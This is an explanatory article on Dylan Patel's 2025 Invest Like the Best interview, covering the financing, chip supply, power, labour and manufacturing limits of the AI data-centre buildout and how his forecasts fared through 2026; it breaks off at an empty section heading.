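# Dylan Patel on the trillion-dollar AI buildout: the 2025 Invest Like the Best interview and its forecasts

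## The interview and the terms it uses

Invest Like the Best's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2025) is a two-hour podcast interview about the data centres that technology companies are building to train and run AI models. Patrick O'Shaughnessy, who runs the investment firm Positive Sum and founded the show's publisher, Colossus, interviews Dylan Patel, founder and chief executive of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The show notes, Invest Like the Best's *Dylan Patel*, number it episode 442 and carry an advertisement for software that investment managers use. The show's description, reproduced in Podnews' *Invest Like the Best with Patrick O'Shaughnessy*, addresses professional investors first, then chief executives, entrepreneurs and strategists. In keeping with that audience, the conversation focuses on costs, margins and which companies will win, and does not cover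 the safety of the models.

In Sequoia's 2026 interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said he had moderated internet hardware forums from the age of 12, worked for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm, and started SemiAnalysis as a blog on his 24th birthday. By the time of the interview, SemiAnalysis had 90 people, including many engineers and many former hedge-fund staff.

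The transcript in circulation is unofficial and contains misheard words. For example, "4.0" usually means GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The transcript also has Patel calling himself "much more embarrassed than a lot of people" about AI. He almost certainly said "bearish", since he goes on to list people who are more bullish than he is, and the publisher's notes title that chapter "The Bullish and Bearish Perspectives on AI". Patel considers himself less bullish than Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, but among the most bullish on how far AI can eventually go.

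The timing of the interview explains some of the excitement. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had just announced a large investment in OpenAI, and OpenAI had reportedly signed a $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle. Two weeks earlier, in *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) had described Elon Musk's Colossus 1 in Memphis, then the largest single computing cluster in operation, with some 230,000 chips and about 300 megawatts of power. They already considered it small compared with the gigawatt site that would follow. Patel told O'Shaughnessy that when a colleague recently dismissed a newly found 500-megawatt site, he agreed at once and only later realized how much power that was.

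### What SemiAnalysis can see

In a short account of his method on Invest Like the Best, Patel says that language models search permits and regulatory filings, image-recognition software analyzes satellite photographs, and people check the results of both. Clients receive a spreadsheet and a report about every two weeks. He launched the product with three people and thinks it might once have taken 50 or 100, if it had been possible at all. He says the product is the firm's second-largest source of revenue.

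SemiAnalysis' sales page, *Datacenter Industry Model*, describes how the firm tracks more than 5,000 sites. Analysts start with property records and zoning changes, which often appear before any announcement. They then use satellite images to spot grading, foundations and steel. Once the roof is on, they estimate the intended capacity from the size of the generator yard and the cooling plant, and later they look for the site's power supply in utility filings and freedom-of-information requests. Finally, they compare total capacity with estimated shipments of AI chips. The model's buyers are cloud companies watching each other, chip and equipment makers planning production, and investors. Patel also gathers information at conferences. He told Sequoia that he goes to more than 40 a year, where people in the trade tell him who supplies whom and roughly at what price.

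Outsiders cannot check SemiAnalysis's estimate because the company sells its model privately, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. The research institute Epoch AI does similar work publicly and explains its approach in its *Methodology*. Its analysts count the cooling units outside a building and the fans on each, estimate how much heat that equipment can remove, and use that to work out how much power the computers must be drawing. They estimate that their result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times in five. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far more than it could have held, because they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

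Even a good power estimate leaves some things uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts one Nebraska site at 237 megawatts of computing equipment and $9 billion, but lists the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Permits describe plans, which can change. Counts of what is under construction can also differ widely. In 2026 SemiAnalysis attacked an estimate by the firm Sightline Climate that builders had started on only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States that year. By SemiAnalysis' count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under way.

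Patel's favourite example shows the limits of the method. When his team sees the cooling fans start to turn at an Amazon data centre, it concludes that the site is now earning money and adjusts its forecast of Amazon's revenue. That is a fair inference if a tenant has signed a contract, but the fans are evidence only that chips are drawing power. Satellite images can't show whether the tenant earns back the rent or what the next model will be able to do.

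Patel is fairly open about his interests. He said on Invest Like the Best that he provides data "so people can trade on" it. His most recent investment was in Periodic Labs, a start-up of mostly former OpenAI staff that trains models on the results of real chemistry experiments. He said compliance rules kept him from owning stocks, and he still could not buy them in 2026. He told Sequoia that by then companies had contributed more than $50 million of hardware to his public chip benchmark. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Oracle and OpenAI, all of which SemiAnalysis covers, were among the firms lending computing power or helping in other ways. The journalist Abram Brown, in *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, called him a hybrid of media, tech and investing.

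Patel's firm does well when a great deal is being built and nobody is sure what it is worth, and sceptics buy its data too, so he does not necessarily need the boom to succeed. In the interview he describes investors who thought OpenAI could never pay Oracle but bought Oracle's shares anyway, having seen the deals coming "through our data or some other means". His stake in start-ups and his social circle incline him more clearly towards optimism; one of his flatmates was a researcher at Anthropic.

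### One gigawatt, from the substation to the token

Most of the interview's vocabulary falls into place along the path from a power line to a paying customer.

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, and the industry uses it to measure the size of data centres. Patel compares a planned 2-gigawatt OpenAI site with the entire consumption of Philadelphia. Some of a site's power goes to cooling and electrical losses rather than to the computers. Epoch AI assumes that at peak a whole site draws 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment if it is run by a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta), and 1.4 times as much otherwise. One gigawatt for the whole site therefore leaves between 710 and 830 megawatts for computing. Patel does not say whether his gigawatts measure the whole site or only the computing equipment, so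 his figures are uncertain by that margin.

The computing equipment consists mainly of accelerators, chips built for AI work. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but some large buyers use custom chips instead, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Patel told Sequoia in 2026 that Nvidia's chips were reaching 1,400 watts each. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power by about 1.74 to account for the processors, memory and networking around it, which gives about 2,400 watts per chip. On those numbers, a one-gigawatt site holds roughly 290,000 to 340,000 accelerators.

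Buying them accounts for most of the capital expenditure, the money a company spends up front on lasting assets. Patel put the whole cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt, with about $35 billion of it going to Nvidia. Epoch AI's model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or typically $30 billion per gigawatt of the whole site, both well below Patel's figure. Costs have also risen since the interview. *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, a Chinese report by 李 on an October 2026 panel with Patel, gives more than $60 billion, up from about $40 billion in 2024.

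How a data centre is financed depends on who owns it. A hyperscaler can build largely from its own profits. A neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips, has to borrow, and its lenders want to know that the tenant will pay. The tenant is often a lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and labs are financially weaker than hyperscalers. A richer company therefore sometimes provides a backstop, a promise to pay if the data centre's customer does not. Patel gives the example of Google, which was backstopping sites run by the cryptocurrency miner TeraWulf that would house Google's own chips.

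The lab must now divide its gigawatt between training and inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics puzzles, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and the lab sells its use by the token.

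The number of tokens a gigawatt yields depends partly on the chosen speed and model quality. In a hypothetical example Patel gave Sequoia, one piece of hardware can serve 100 users at once at 10 tokens a second each, for 1,000 tokens a second in all, or a single user at 250 tokens a second. The single user gets answers 25 times as fast, but each token takes four times as much machine time. The quality of the model matters even more. In Patel's rough proportions on Invest Like the Best, a lab could use the same gigawatt to serve a thousand units of a bad model, one unit of a good one, or a tenth of a unit of an amazing one. He calls the study of these trade-offs "tokenomics", a word he took from cryptocurrency.

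The path ends with paying customers. In September 2025 the programming tool Cursor had nearly $1 billion of run-rate revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) and paid most of it to Anthropic for tokens. Anthropic spent its gross profit on computing power for training, so the money went back up the path to hardware makers. Patel says Nvidia bears no risk in this arrangement, while "everyone in the middle has got a lot of risk".

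### The argument in four premises

Patel talks quickly and out of order, and he never sets out his case step by step. Put in sequence, it needs four premises:

1. More computing power gives better models.
2. Better models are worth more than they cost.
3. Labs and their partners can raise the money before the revenue arrives.
4. Builders can finish the sites in time.

If all four hold, a lab that waits for revenue before buying computing power will lose to one that does not, and the spending makes sense even though it looks reckless at signing.

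The first premise rests on scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's error to the computing power, data and model size used to train it. Patel says the pattern has held over more than ten orders of magnitude, and that each new tier of performance takes about ten times as much computing power as the last. Scaling laws predict error but not economic value, so he also needs the second premise to justify the expense. His argument for that value is an analogy in which a business staffed by 13-year-olds can do far more than one staffed by 6-year-olds, and one staffed by experienced engineers can do more still, though only a few years separate each group from the next. To indicate how much money is at stake, he cites the $2 trillion that he says the world pays its software developers.

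The third premise follows from the order of events. A lab needs the cluster before it can train the model, and the model before it can find customers, who then need time to learn how to use it. Someone else has to pay for the cluster in the meantime. The fourth premise rests on chips becoming outdated while a site is delayed. Patel imagines a next generation ten times as fast at three times the cost, which would lower the rent anyone could charge for the old one.

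SemiAnalysis' records provide direct evidence about the fourth premise and, through signed contracts, about part of the third. Patel bases the first two on the history of earlier models, his own use of current ones, and the fact that "all the tech giants believe it". He told O'Shaughnessy, "If the models don't improve, we're absolutely screwed," and he expected an American recession if progress stopped after another year of building.

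Yet he also says that if the models were frozen six months on, their skill at software alone would still be a godsend for the economy. The two statements are compatible because they concern different people. Businesses everywhere could gain from cheap software even if the companies that paid for the chips never get their money back. He compares the buildout to Britain's railways, which the country needed but still overbuilt.

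## Paying for computing power before the revenue arrives

Patel's third premise, that labs and their partners can raise the money before there is a model to earn it back, is the easiest to check because he gives so many figures for it. OpenAI got ahead by putting far more computing power into GPT-3 and GPT-4 than its rivals did, at a manageable cost of a few hundred million dollars. The sums are now much larger. Patel told Invest Like the Best that even Meta, with its enormous advertising profits, had turned to the investment firm Apollo for about $30 billion to build one site in Louisiana. That money paid for the building, and Meta still had to buy the chips.

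### What a gigawatt costs and what it rents for

OpenAI mostly rents its computing power. Patel puts the rent at $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year on five-year contracts, so each gigawatt commits OpenAI to $50–75 billion. Altman wanted at least ten gigawatts, which would come to $500–750 billion or more.

The owner spends about $50 billion per gigawatt, nearly all of it at the start. That figure may be too low for a whole site. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a mid-2026 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), Dylan Patel said that the $40–50 billion usually quoted covers only the computing equipment, and that buildings and power plants are extra.

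Even at $50 billion, the owner's margin is thin. An owner who borrows the whole sum at 6% and repays it over five years needs $11.9 billion a year, before paying for electricity or staff. At 8%, that rises to $12.5 billion. If the rent is near the bottom of Patel's range, the owner loses money unless the building, which should last 15 to 20 years, is still worth a lot after those five years. The owner's profit therefore depends heavily on the interest rate, which lenders set partly by judging how likely the tenant is to pay.

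### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

OpenAI can't borrow cheaply the way big technology companies can, so it looked to Nvidia for funding. Under a deal announced in September 2025, Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built ten gigawatts of computing capacity, or $10 billion for each gigawatt.

The obvious objection is that this financing is circular. OpenAI pays Oracle, Oracle pays Nvidia, and Nvidia pays OpenAI, so all three can report growth while the same money circulates among them. Patel described this loop and called it an "infinite money glitch". He then took that back, but conceded that some of the money does return to where it started.

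Patel puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $50 billion. Nvidia invests $10 billion, and OpenAI has to raise the other $40 billion from lenders, infrastructure funds or a partner. About $35 billion of the total goes to Nvidia, which keeps $26.25 billion as gross profit at its 75% margin. Patel says about half of this profit returns to OpenAI, but Nvidia's $10 billion investment is only 38% of it. His rounder figures, $40 billion in sales and $30 billion in gross profit, give 33%. For "half" to be right, Nvidia would have to invest $13–15 billion per gigawatt.

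The slip doesn't weaken his main point that Nvidia is cutting its price in exchange for shares. If Nvidia returns $10 billion on a $35 billion sale, the discount is 29%. The remaining $25 billion has to come from sources other than Nvidia, so most of the money is not circular.

The complaint is stronger when applied to Nvidia's accounts. By taking shares, Nvidia can report $35 billion of sales on that gigawatt and a gross margin of 75%, whereas an ordinary 29% price cut would reduce those figures to $25 billion and 65%. The shares are also poor protection, because they would lose most of their value just when OpenAI stopped buying chips.

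Nvidia has a reason to fund OpenAI because Google and Amazon will pay up front for data centres full of their own custom chips, but not necessarily for the same capacity in Nvidia's. Nvidia also has plenty of cash, and Patel thinks it has no chance of getting permission to buy a large company. For OpenAI, $10 billion covers roughly the first year's rent on a gigawatt, which gives it a year to work out a business model. The money also reassures whoever is paying for the building. Patel leaves open how OpenAI would cover the next four years.

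### Oracle's $300 billion contract

Oracle is betting that OpenAI will be able to pay in those later years too. It signed a $300 billion contract when OpenAI's run-rate revenue was, by Patel's estimate, about $16 billion. Spread evenly over five years, the contract costs $60 billion a year, nearly four times that revenue.

Patel expects Oracle to spend about $200 billion on data centres and chips and to make a $100 billion profit if OpenAI pays in full. That profit is half of what Oracle spends, as it would be with $75 billion of rent on a $50 billion site, so he is assuming the top of his own range. He also leaves out interest and running costs. He thinks that in most scenarios where Oracle is paid in full, OpenAI is worth something like $5–10 trillion.

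Microsoft had already declined a commitment of this size. It paused a number of data centres in the second half of 2024, and Patel guesses that its managers did not want to build $300 billion of capacity for a tenant that couldn't pay for it. This caution also cost Microsoft money, because it then ran short of capacity and signed a $19 billion contract with the neocloud Nebius, which Patel thinks will make at least $6 billion of gross profit on the deal.

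Investors and suppliers soon had doubts about OpenAI too. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel recalled that shares in Oracle and CoreWeave sank in late 2025 and that suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money. After OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion, the suppliers said they had always believed in it.

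A year later investors were worrying about Oracle again. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company raised another $20 billion in November 2026, about half in shares and half in debt. Oracle then announced that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract and that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete. This doesn't settle Patel's concern, which was whether OpenAI can afford the rent.

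### What an old chip is worth

A neocloud can avoid depending on OpenAI by renting chips to many customers for a few months at a time. Patel calls this a terrible business, although it looks wonderful at first. In his simplified numbers, an Nvidia Blackwell chip costs its owner $2 an hour over six years, and a customer on a six-month contract will pay $3.50 to $4 an hour.

Owners of old chips can lose money when the much faster next generation that Patel imagines arrives. The new chip costs $6 an hour and does the work of ten old ones, so an old chip has to compete at $0.60. An owner who collects $3.75 an hour for two years and $0.60 for the next four averages $1.65, which is less than the chip costs. If the new chip arrives a year later, the average is $2.18 and the owner makes a small profit. Profit for owners who rent out chips on short contracts therefore depends on when Nvidia releases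 the next generation.

Under a long contract, the tenant bears the loss when the chip becomes outdated, because in the fifth year it is still paying the price agreed in the first. This is fine for the owner if the tenant is Microsoft, whose debt investors consider safer than the US government's. If the tenant is OpenAI, it might be unable to pay, and the owner would then bear the loss.

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, has turned this into an argument against the whole industry. As Patel summarizes it, Burry thinks an AI chip has a useful life of three years or less, while its owners spread the cost over four or five. Using Patel's figures, $35 billion of Nvidia equipment costs $7 billion a year if spread over five years and $11.7 billion a year if spread over three. The higher amount would take up most or all of the $10–15 billion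 annual rent before the owner had paid for the building, the power or the loan. If Burry is right, the owners' reported profits are too high, and long contracts only delay the consequences.

In March 2026 Patel argued that an H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Buyers couldn't get as many new chips as they wanted, he said, so the rent for an H100 depended on how much money a customer could make with it. That amount had gone up because an H100 could produce more tokens with GPT-5.4 than it ever could with GPT-4, and GPT-5.4 was a much better model. He agreed that if buyers could get all the new chips they wanted, the rent would fall, perhaps from $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

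He had some evidence for this. AI labs were signing two- and three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, when the chips cost $1.40 an hour over five years. That is a gross margin of 42%, up from 30% on the earlier $2 contracts. (Patel says about 35% for the earlier ones, but $0.60 on $2 is 30%.)

Prices then rose much further. By late November 2026 SpaceX was offering 50,000 H200s, a later version of the H100, for about $5 an hour each. That was 23% below the going rate, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news report on SemiAnalysis' research. Even the discounted price was several times what the falling-price argument predicted. Burry's argument has so far been wrong about 2026 rents, but it could still prove right if supply catches up, because Patel's answer depends on scarcity.

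### What the labs earned in 2026

In 2026, the labs could afford high rents for computing power. At the time of the interview, Patel estimated the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $24 billion. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined figure at $100 billion by July 2026. Patel said that Anthropic turned a profit from the second quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI might do so in the third. These claims do not come from either company's accounts.

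He explains the change through revenue per megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt. Labs typically pay $10–15 million a year for a megawatt. OpenAI once lost money serving GPT-4, but Anthropic was now earning as much as $50 million per megawatt. Labs use only about 40% of their computing power for inference, so if the $50 million counts only that part, Anthropic earns about $20 million for each megawatt it pays for, which is moderately above its costs.

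Anthropic is also an awkward test case for Patel's argument that labs must commit early. Amodei had signed up for less computing power than Anthropic might need, to avoid risking bankruptcy. In March 2026 Patel thought this was a serious mistake. Anthropic's revenue was growing by $4–6 billion a month, and he estimated that it needed another four gigawatts just to serve its new customers.

Some of the extra capacity came from Elon Musk. In 2025 Patel had warned that Musk's AI company, xAI, might not raise enough capital. He said it could finish its Colossus 2 data centre but would not get to three gigawatts without a real business. That business became leasing capacity to competitors. By mid-2026 SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI data centres, was charging Anthropic and Google $25–40 million per megawatt a year, around two or three times the usual rate. Patel claims that SpaceX will recover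 its whole investment in a year, but if a gigawatt costs $50 billion, it would take 15 months at the highest price and two years at the lowest.

Anthropic held back, later paid far more for the computing power it lacked, and by Patel's own account still became profitable before OpenAI. Waiting worked only because others were less careful than Amodei. Musk had built capacity without a customer, so there was some for Anthropic to lease.

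### The overbuilding warning

Patel warns of a recession only if the models stop improving, and the potential loss grows with each tenfold increase in spending. Investors could absorb $50 billion that never earned a return, but Patel doesn't think they could absorb $500 billion. He expects such a recession to reach Taiwan and probably South Korea as well.

Patel says that most American economic growth in late 2025 came from building AI infrastructure. If companies held that spending flat, this source of growth would disappear, which could cause a recession even if no one defaulted.

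In 2025 optimists replied that the builders were the most profitable companies in the world and could stop spending at any time. Patel also took comfort from Britain's railway boom, which absorbed about 6% of national income, far more than AI was costing America. The railway comparison still holds. He put worldwide capital expenditure for 2026 at a little over $1 trillion, with about 70% of new capacity in the United States, so the American share would be somewhat more than 2% of the country's economy.

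The first reply has weakened because by mid-2026, Patel said, the hyperscalers were spending all the cash they generated and borrowing more. SemiAnalysis projected $11 trillion of capital expenditure from 2024 to 2029, with $5 trillion of it funded by debt. Meta had recently borrowed at 5–6%, and Patel guessed that it would happily pay 8%, though he admitted to "vibing" that number. An extra 2.5 percentage points on $5 trillion would add $125 billion a year in interest, and other borrowers would also have to pay more.

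### The autumn of 2026

AI shares fell while the models were still improving, which was not the scenario Patel had described. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300, its top Blackwell chips, also fell in November, by 10%, according to SemiAnalysis. It was the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The firm blamed new supply and denied that demand was weakening, as 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports. For most of the year, buyers had reserved almost every new chip for as long as five years, leaving hardly any short-term market. Now Nvidia's partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to three gigawatts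 without waiting for customers, and new US export rules had left another 300 megawatts without tenants.

Musk replied that there were two markets: clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, while large clusters with fast connections were getting more expensive. He rents out computing power, so he has an incentive to say this, but he was also trying to rent GB300s from others to run his Grok model while Colossus 2 was used mainly for training. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was gloomier, describing a sudden oversupply.

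SpaceX's prices are hard to reconcile with a real glut. 钛媒体 reports that the company cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, which is still five or six times Patel's $2 cost. The H200s it was offering are more worrying for Patel's case, because they were available only after Anthropic, one of the tenants best able to pay, decided not to renew its lease on them.

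Patel's own firm had already changed its forecast. On 13 November, only 11 days after its previous update, SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of worldwide spending on accelerators in 2030 from $1.531 trillion to $923 billion, according to 钛媒体's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测*. 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, gives the path year by year:

| Year | New forecast | Change from previous forecast |
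|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | Almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% |

Spending still more than doubles in four years, but it grows by only 5% in 2029. Much of the cut reflects cheaper chips. The total area of silicon in the accelerators, a better guide to how many chips the factories will make, falls by only 15% in 2030.

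SemiAnalysis reduced its forecast of how much computing power the labs would add, so that their revenue could plausibly cover the cost. It did so mainly because the labs had added new revenue more slowly in the third quarter, and because lenders and shareholders had become warier of AI infrastructure, especially projects without a hyperscaler behind them. Delays to American data centres were a smaller factor.

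This is a significant change from 2025, when the danger Patel described was that the models would stop improving. A year later his firm, SemiAnalysis, was forecasting far less spending even though the models had kept improving. It remains more optimistic than most investors about the labs' revenue, but it now stresses that a project gets financed only if the average investor believes in it, which better models don't guarantee.

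SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for Nvidia the most. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the firm lowered its estimate of Nvidia's accelerator revenue by 22% for 2027 and 66% for 2030. Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds, which now find it harder to borrow, while its rival Broadcom can guarantee loans for its own customers. In 2025 Patel said that Nvidia was holding no risk.

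## Chips, power and labour in the United States and China

A year after Patel said that Nvidia was holding no risk, Nvidia had begun to take on some. 李 reports that in October 2026 Patel described deals in which Nvidia agrees to rent a neocloud's cluster at a price that leaves the owner almost no profit. If the owner finds a customer who will pay more, Nvidia takes a share of the revenue. Lambda, a neocloud building a cluster for Anthropic, had to accept a similar deal with a revenue share of about 10%. Nvidia offers these terms because many of its buyers can't otherwise get loans and because its competitors now supply finance with their chips.

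### Nvidia and its challengers

In 2025 Patel expected Nvidia to stay ahead, partly because a rival has to match a whole system, not just a chip. In a Blackwell rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at 1.8 terabytes a second, and even Nvidia and its suppliers had trouble manufacturing the racks. He told Invest Like the Best that he had never been keen on start-ups making accelerators, because they need too much capital, have to get too many things right at once, and compete with Google, Amazon and AMD. He saw no technical leap big enough to make up for that. He saw better openings in neglected parts of the supply chain, such as electrical transformers, which he said had hardly changed in 50 to 100 years.

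Nvidia also got priority at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. It asked for capacity before Google or Amazon did, signed orders it couldn't cancel, and had secured memory and circuit boards for the chips. By March 2026 SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to take around 70% of TSMC's 3-nanometre production in 2027.

Google realized too late how many chips it would need. In 2025 it agreed to sell Anthropic about a million of its TPUs. Patel, who reconstructed these events from factory orders, thinks Anthropic saw the shortage coming before Google's managers did. Demand for Google's Gemini models then jumped, but TSMC could offer only 5–10% more capacity for 2026. Google had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia chips, though TPUs suited it better.

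Custom chips appeal strongly to a lab that is short of cash because Google and Amazon will often pay for the data centre too. When Google lacks its own space, it sells TPUs to an operator such as Fluidstack and backstops the building. Broadcom supplies TPUs to Anthropic and lets it pay in something like instalments. A lab might therefore choose a custom chip even if it thinks Nvidia's is better.

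By October 2026, Patel's data showed Nvidia's share of the industry's demand for chip wafers and memory starting to slip. Google was selling TPUs to outside customers, Amazon was making Trainium easier to program, and OpenAI and Anthropic were developing their own chips. Nvidia still competes strongly on performance. Its Blackwell chips cost about 50% more than the previous generation and reportedly do 3 to 30 times as much work. But in November SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Nvidia's 2030 revenue much more deeply than its forecast for the market as a whole. Patel's doubts about start-ups have held up better than his confidence in Nvidia, because the challengers he now worries about are Nvidia's largest customers.

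### Power

Patel told Invest Like the Best that data centres used 3–4% of American electricity, about half of it for AI, and that this was "literally nothing". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in a 2024 report for the US Department of Energy, estimated a slightly higher share, 4.4% in 2023, and projected 6.7–12% by 2028. In March 2026, Patel forecast 10% for 2028.

Patel blames the shortage on America's lack of recent practice in expanding its power supply. For about 40 years the country mostly replaced coal plants with gas plants and added little to its total supply, so it no longer had enough factories or workers to expand quickly. This fairly explains how the shortage began, but demand is no longer small. The laboratory's 4.4% figure equals an average of 20 gigawatts. In March 2026 Patel expected builders to add about 20 gigawatts of computing equipment in America that year, which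 would need 24–26 gigawatts of supply after cooling and electrical losses.

The longest queues were for turbines and transformers. Combined-cycle plants, the most efficient gas plants, use the exhaust heat from one turbine to drive a second, and only three companies make large turbines for them. GE Vernova and Mitsubishi said they would double production. Buyers waited two years for transformers, partly because few factories could cure the coils. Korean suppliers had also sold out, so buyers were looking for ways to import Chinese transformers. Musk shipped power equipment from Poland.

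Many builders now avoid the wait by generating power on site with less efficient machines. One company wires rows of diesel truck engines together. Nebius uses ship engines at a New Jersey site that serves Microsoft, and others use converted aircraft engines or fuel cells. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment that have orders from data centres, and expects about half of the capacity added at the end of the decade to bypass the grid.

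This power is expensive, but data centres can afford it. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel says a builder could pay as much as $3,500 for an alternative. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds up to $2 billion per gigawatt, or 4% of a $50 billion site. A builder would lose far more by leaving the chips idle for a year.

Patel said that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, were bringing in rules that would let them cut a large user's power by half with 24 or 72 hours' notice. A data centre would then have to run its own generators, but with so many on one site, it might break its air-pollution permit after running them for eight hours in a month.

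The same rules could make room for more data centres. A grid has to be big enough for the hottest afternoon of the year, so much of its capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that if batteries or backup generators covered the peak hours, data centres could use another 20% of the American grid, or about 200 gigawatts. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

### Labour

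Patel said in 2025 that wages had doubled for electricians willing to travel to data-centre sites. He compared West Texas to how it was during the fracking boom of 2015, when people could earn a lot there without much training. In March 2026 he thought wages would probably double or triple again, and he called labour a "humongous constraint".

Dwarkesh Patel told Dylan Patel that OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and America has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel's answer is to move much of the work into factories, which would ship whole rows of servers with the power, cooling and cables already connected. Most of those factories would be in Korea, Southeast Asia and China, so this would ease America's labour shortage but increase its dependence on imports from a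 region it worries about relying on.

The cost of local opposition is harder to estimate. In August 2026 Patel complained about bans and moratoriums on data centres in several states and said they would raise costs. Two months later his firm argued that moratoriums mattered less than people thought.

### From power to lithography and memory

The notes to a 2026 interview with Patel by Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, list the main bottlenecks as chip packaging in 2023, data centres and power in 2024–25, and chip factories from 2026. This order makes sense because the shortages that suppliers can fix quickly end first. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years.

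In March 2026 Patel said that power would not stop America from expanding and that ASML would be the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. This Dutch company is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a chip and cost $300–400 million each.

He calculates the limit from the number of times a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, must pass through one of these machines. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, needs about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, and each passes through 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips each year takes roughly three and a half machines.

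ASML was making about 70 machines a year, and Patel expected a little over 100 in 2030. By then the world would have about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none of the machines were used to make chips for phones or computers. Altman alone wanted a gigawatt a week, about a quarter of that output.

Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the shortage could last. He estimated that $6 billion spent on chip factories eventually supports more than $1 trillion of AI revenue, so somebody ought to pay for more of ASML's machines. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel agreed that $10 billion for Carl Zeiss, which makes the machines' mirrors, would help. But he said every other supplier would need money too, and he didn't expect anyone to provide it before 2029. Zeiss had only recently accepted that it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines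 a year.

Manufacturers could also go back to older factories that don't need EUV, but Patel thinks the results would be much worse. Blackwell can run some models about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the previous generation, because its chips are better connected, although its raw calculating speed is only two or three times as high. This example partly weakens his argument, because Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing, so much of the gain came from better design. He accepts that some design improvements would carry over to older factories.

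On his own figures, lithography also looks unlikely to limit the buildout for the next few years. In August he expected the world to add 90–100 gigawatts of computing equipment in 2029, about half of what lithography machines could theoretically support in 2030.

Memory is a more immediate problem. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which takes three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Manufacturers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and new factories will not add much supply until late 2027 or 2028. In *The Infinite Demand for Tokens, Claude Mythos, and Supply Constraints* (2026), an Invest Like the Best episode recorded in April, Patel expects shortages of both memory and processors to last until then.

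In October he added substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of the server. Their Japanese makers were expanding cautiously, and he now ranked substrates among the most serious limits. Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst on the same panel, stressed memory and said its makers' gross margins had reached 88–90%. Investors feared prices would collapse when the new factories opened.

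### Counting the gigawatts

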